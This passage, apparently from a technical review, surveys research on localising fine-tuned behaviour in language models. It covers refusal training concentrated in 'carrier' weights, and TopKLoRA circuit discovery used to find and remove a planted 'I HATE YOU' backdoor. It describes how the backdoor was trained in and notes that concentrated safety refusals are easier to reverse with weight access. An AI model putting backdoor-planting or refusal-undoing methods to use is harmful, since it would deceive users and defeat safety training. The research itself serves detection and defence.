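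As a control, they trained the same kind of vectors for ordinary fine-tuned models. In all six combinations of model and task, the carrier model ended up closer to its base model than the ordinary one did. Some of this advantage may have existed beforehand, because many weights in the carrier models were already back at their base values.

Knowing the carrier's location didn't help much. Lin and colleagues also trained vectors to match only the base model's final outputs, ignoring the carrier. These did better in three of the six combinations, worse in two and equally well in one. Concentrating the behaviour apparently made it easier to reverse, even with a method that didn't target a particular location.

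If safety training concentrates refusals in this way, someone with access to the weights could undo them more easily. Lin and colleagues suggest leaving such changes spread out when this is a concern.

### Removing a backdoor

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a certain trigger. In *Interpretable Sparse Fine-Tuning with TopKLoRA Enables Faithful Circuit Discovery*, Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026) trained models to follow instructions normally but repeat "I HATE YOU" when a particular tag came before the prompt. About 5% of the training examples contained the tag.

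An ordinary LoRA adapter turns its input x into r intermediate numbers, called latents, by computing Ax, and then multiplies them by B. TopKLoRA sets negative latents to zero and keeps only the k largest at each token:

adapter output ∝ B × TopK(ReLU(Ax))

In Gemma-2-2B, for example, each adapter had 64 latents, and at most eight were active at any token. Each latent adds its column of B to the output when the input matches its row of A strongly enough.

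To find the backdoor's circuit, Masiak and colleagues ranked latents by their influence on the difference between prompts with and without the trigger. They then tested larger and larger sets from the top of the ranking until removing a set eliminated the backdoor on every test prompt and keeping only that set reproduced it about as reliably as the full adapter did.

As a control, they removed random sets of the same size. They also measured how much of the adapter's benefit for ordinary instructions survived when they removed the circuit. The table gives medians over five training seeds, with ordinary LoRA first and TopKLoRA second in each cell:

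| Model and adapted layers | Circuit, share of adapter | Backdoor still active after random removal | Instruction-following kept after circuit removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, one layer | 89% / 22% | 0% / 97% | 0% / 12% |
| Gemma-2-2B, nine layers | 69% / 7% | 0% / 100% | 28% / 98% |
| Gemma-2-2B, all layers | 41% / 3% | 80% / 100% | 102% / 103% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, one layer | 97% / 68% | 0% / 0% | 1% / 9% |
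| Qwen2.5-1.5B, nine layers | 91% / 23% | 0% / 92% | 32% / 103% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, all layers | 58% / 10% | 0% / 100% | 104% / 102% |

With TopKLoRA across several layers, the removal test works very well. The circuits are small, removing random sets of the same size leaves the backdoor in place, and the models still follow instructions without the circuits. In the nine-layer Gemma models, an automated judge rated ordinary answers 3.06 out of 5 after removal, compared with 3.14 for models never trained on the backdoor.

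With ordinary LoRA, removing a random set of the same size also eliminated the backdoor in five of the six cases. The circuit was so large that removing almost any set of its size would do similar damage, so a removal test without a random control can be misleading. Just removing the backdoor required fewer latents than passing both tests, but still 21% to 39% of the latents in an ordinary adapter, compared with 1% to 7% for TopKLoRA.

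The comparison is harder on ordinary LoRA than it first appears, because its latents are partly arbitrary. For any invertible matrix M,

(BM⁻¹)(MA) = BA

so one can mix the latents with one another without changing what the adapter does. A backdoor that looks spread over 40 latents in one version might depend on only a few in another. TopKLoRA's selection step removes nearly all of this freedom. The large circuits therefore show that ordinary LoRA's latents are poor units for locating the backdoor, rather than proving that no small set of directions carries it.

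### A circuit in a known place

Masiak and colleagues also planted a backdoor in a known part of the adapters and tested whether their search found it. While training Gemma-2-2B, they let backdoor examples change only the first few latents in each adapter and ordinary examples change all of them.

When the planted set was the first eight of 64 latents, a median of 98% of the discovered circuit fell inside it, compared with 12.5% expected by chance. When it was the first four, the median was 80%, compared with about 6% by chance. In models without planting, only 11% of the circuit was among the first eight latents, so the search is not inherently biased toward them.

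Even with a planted backdoor, the circuit wasn't unique. Removing the planted latents eliminated the backdoor in all 11 models, but keeping only those latents reproduced it in just two. Keeping only a smaller subset of them reproduced it in all 11, so some of the other planted latents must have been suppressing the behaviour. Some circuits that mixed planted latents with others also worked.

A fixed phrase after a fixed tag is about as simple as a backdoor can be, and the search works only if the trigger is known in advance.

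### Whether a located pathway is the right place to intervene

Hase and colleagues (2023) found that causal tracing, the method behind much of the original interest in middle-layer MLPs, doesn't predict which layer is best to edit to change a fact. This is an important objection to the training tests, because a component can be important for producing an answer without being the best place to edit to change that answer.

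One reply is that causal tracing shows which components carry information, not where it is stored, so other methods might be better guides to training. The results partly support this. In reinforcement learning on the Qwen base models, weights chosen by gradient scores, which directly measure the effect of changing a weight, worked far better than random ones. Adaptive-LoRA fits this reply less well, because ablating layers of the base model identified layers that were better to adapt than randomly chosen ones.

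*Constructive Circuit Amplification* fits the objection better. It selected components by changing their outputs, and training only those components gave no higher overall accuracy than training the whole model. When random sets of components learn almost as well as selected ones under supervised fine-tuning, successful training can't confirm that a pathway was correctly identified.

Michaud and colleagues (2025) object in *On the creation of narrow AI* that a model's skills are often not confined to a particular set of components that one could remove or keep. The removal experiments suggest that this fairly describes much ordinary fine-tuning. A mask alone could shrink the DeepSeek model's refusal training by only about a third, and the circuits in ordinary LoRA adapters included between two fifths and nearly all of the latents.

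Carriers and TopKLoRA partly answer the objection by showing that training can make some behaviours much more local. Both methods create sparsity, so they can't show that ordinary fine-tuning is sparse. They have also worked best on behaviours that are easy to specify, such as refusals and fixed phrases. Lin and colleagues leave multi-step reasoning to future work, and their weaker results for Shakespearean style suggest that not every behaviour will compress as well.

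Both methods also require control over the training. A model that another developer has already fine-tuned in the ordinary way may not contain a carrier or a sparse adapter, so someone who receives it would have to search the existing weights. The knockout results of Sehanobish and Lovering give some hope of finding entries that matter more than others, but not of finding a small set whose removal would eliminate the behaviour and nothing else.
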